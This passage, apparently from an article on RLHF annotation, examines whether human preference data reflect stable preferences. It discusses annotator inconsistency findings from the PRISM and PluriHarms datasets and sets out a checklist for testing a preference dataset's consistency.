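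Random shifts in value cancel out over many sessions. But if choosing something raises its value, which is one reading of the Reval results, the order of the questions can shift values in a particular direction, and more sessions of the same kind won't remove that bias.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

The example assumes that the person has some average preference, even if it moves around. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argue that annotators sometimes have no preference at all. They place answers on a range from no signal to strong signal:

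- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion, who responds only because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference, which the annotator forms while answering, carries partial signal.
- A genuine preference stays stable over time, survives rewording and predicts what the person does.

They add a fourth category, measurement artifacts, for answers that reflect a problem with the task, such as a misread response.

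Their four consistency checks compare answers that should match. The temporal check repeats an item later, the framing check rewords it, and the order check swaps the order of the options. The cross-item check compares answers to different questions about the same underlying value. None of them can detect that one annotator consistently understands "helpful" as "informative" while another understands it as "emotionally supportive".

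Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

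These proportions describe only answers that had already failed the test, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of which content people could care about. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference behind them.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing automatic shutdown.

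Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so it is unclear how much of this is due to wording. Ordinary noise could also separate two ratings by 30 points. Independent noise largely cancels in an average across about 90 people, so the 15-point difference between the average ratings of the two reactor prompts suggests a real effect of wording or a real difference in meaning. In the other two pairs, the averages differed by about 1 point or less, so the large individual gaps look more like noise.

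### The effect of removing inconsistent annotators

The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points, but its detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap in mean rating between annotators below and above the median level of inconsistency. Since the two groups are about the same size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

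Ghafouri and colleagues computed the majority judgments by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 judgments (11%) flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of both kinds of flip, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The dataset also contains an unusually large share of borderline prompts, on which judgments flip more easily.

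More seriously, this measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated items. It takes the variance of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divides it by the variance expected for a random set of the same person's ratings. One annotator might rate every prompt about weapons at 90 and every prompt about cooking at 10. Another might rate prompts by their details, giving 90 to the worst prompt on each theme and 10 to the mildest. Each might repeat their own ratings exactly a month later, but the measure would count the second annotator as inconsistent.

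This could explain why the annotators who scored high on inconsistency were also more lenient. They may have judged each request on its details, while stricter annotators reacted to the theme. If so, removing the lenient annotators would discard a stable opinion and make the reward model stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

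They also discuss the reply that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They agree that this is often right for constructed preferences, but say that it doesn't cover non-attitudes or answers that depend on irrelevant features such as presentation order.

If someone picks A over B 75% of the time, a reward model can record that as a lead of 1.1 logits for A, whether the person retrieved the preference or built it while deciding. But different patterns of choice can produce the same 75%. Across four equally common contexts, one person might pick A three times out of four in each, while another might always pick A in three and always pick B in the fourth. A system trained on choices pooled across contexts would recommend A to both people, and in the fourth context it would be wrong about the second person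 every time.

### How to check a preference dataset

Developers rarely report even basic consistency checks. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers don't state how often annotators agreed with one another. Checking whether annotators agree with themselves requires showing them the same items more than once, and most datasets don't include repeated items. The procedure below combines recommendations by Ghafouri and colleagues with the tests used on snack choices.

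1. **Repeat items within and across sessions.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. In a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. That is enough to find people who answer at random. Detecting the difference between 68% and 56% agreement takes about 240 repeats of each kind, so researchers would have to pool annotators.
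2. **Vary order and wording separately.** Swap the positions of the two responses, shuffle the items, and write equivalent versions of some questions. Include exact repeats as well, to show how much answers vary when nothing changes. Someone other than the author should judge whether two wordings are equivalent.
3. **Model trial order.** Record when each choice happened and what came before it. Then test whether earlier choices improve predictions of later ones, and whether a model that updates values fits better forwards than backwards.
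4. **Compare fixed and drifting values on held-out choices.** Predicting choices left out at random from each session shows whether values move at all. Predicting whole sessions that the model has never seen shows what carries over to a new occasion. A drifting model may win the first comparison easily and gain little in the second.
5. **Report what stays stable.** For each type of question, give the average preference, its spread across sessions and wordings, and the agreement between repeats. A developer can then use a single reward where the spread is small, and elsewhere let the reward depend on context or mark it as uncertain.

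The pattern of failures suggests what to do next:

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats disagree even within a session | Near-indifference, inattention or no opinion | Check attention, allow "no preference", give these answers less weight |
| Repeats agree within a session but not across sessions | A shift that lasts for the session | Collect more sessions and model the shift |
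| Agreement fades as the gap between trials grows | Drifting values, effects of earlier choices, or memory of recent answers | Randomise earlier choices and vary the pauses |
| Answers change when the responses swap places | A habit of favouring one position | Balance positions and estimate the bias |
| Exact repeats agree but reworded versions don't | The wording shapes the preference, or the versions differ in meaning | Have other people check the versions, then report results by wording |
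| Each person is consistent but people disagree | Different values, or different readings of the question | Ask annotators what they took the question to mean |

These causes are likely but not proven. Someone who remembers their earlier answer can look consistent without having a settled preference. Someone who has learned something new may disagree with their earlier answer for good reason, in which case the newer answer is the better guide.

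A preference that passes every check is known to be stable only under the conditions tested. Ratings of food taste predicted choices just as well after two weeks, but many of the same choices changed immediately when people were asked to consider health. Comparisons among more than two responses need a separate check, because adding a third option can change which of the other two people prefer.

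### Whose context counts

Suppose the checks work perfectly and show that someone reliably picks the tastier meal when choosing freely and the healthier one after a reminder about health. A good model can predict both preferences, but the data can't determine which one a meal-planning system should serve. A defender of stored values might say that the reminder corrected an oversight, or that it put pressure on the person. A construction theorist would say that the person has two preferences, neither of which is the original.

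Developers answer this question, intentionally or not, when they choose annotators, instructions and a way to combine judgments. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), current projects make these choices in very different ways, and their technical reports often justify them only partly or not at all.

Asking people which of their preferences they endorse is a reasonable start, but their answer is also a judgment made in a particular context. Averaging over contexts doesn't avoid the decision either, because the average depends on how often the developer samples each one. For the person who picks A in three contexts and B in the fourth, collecting twice as much data in the fourth would lower A's share from 75% to 60%, even though their preferences hadn't changed.
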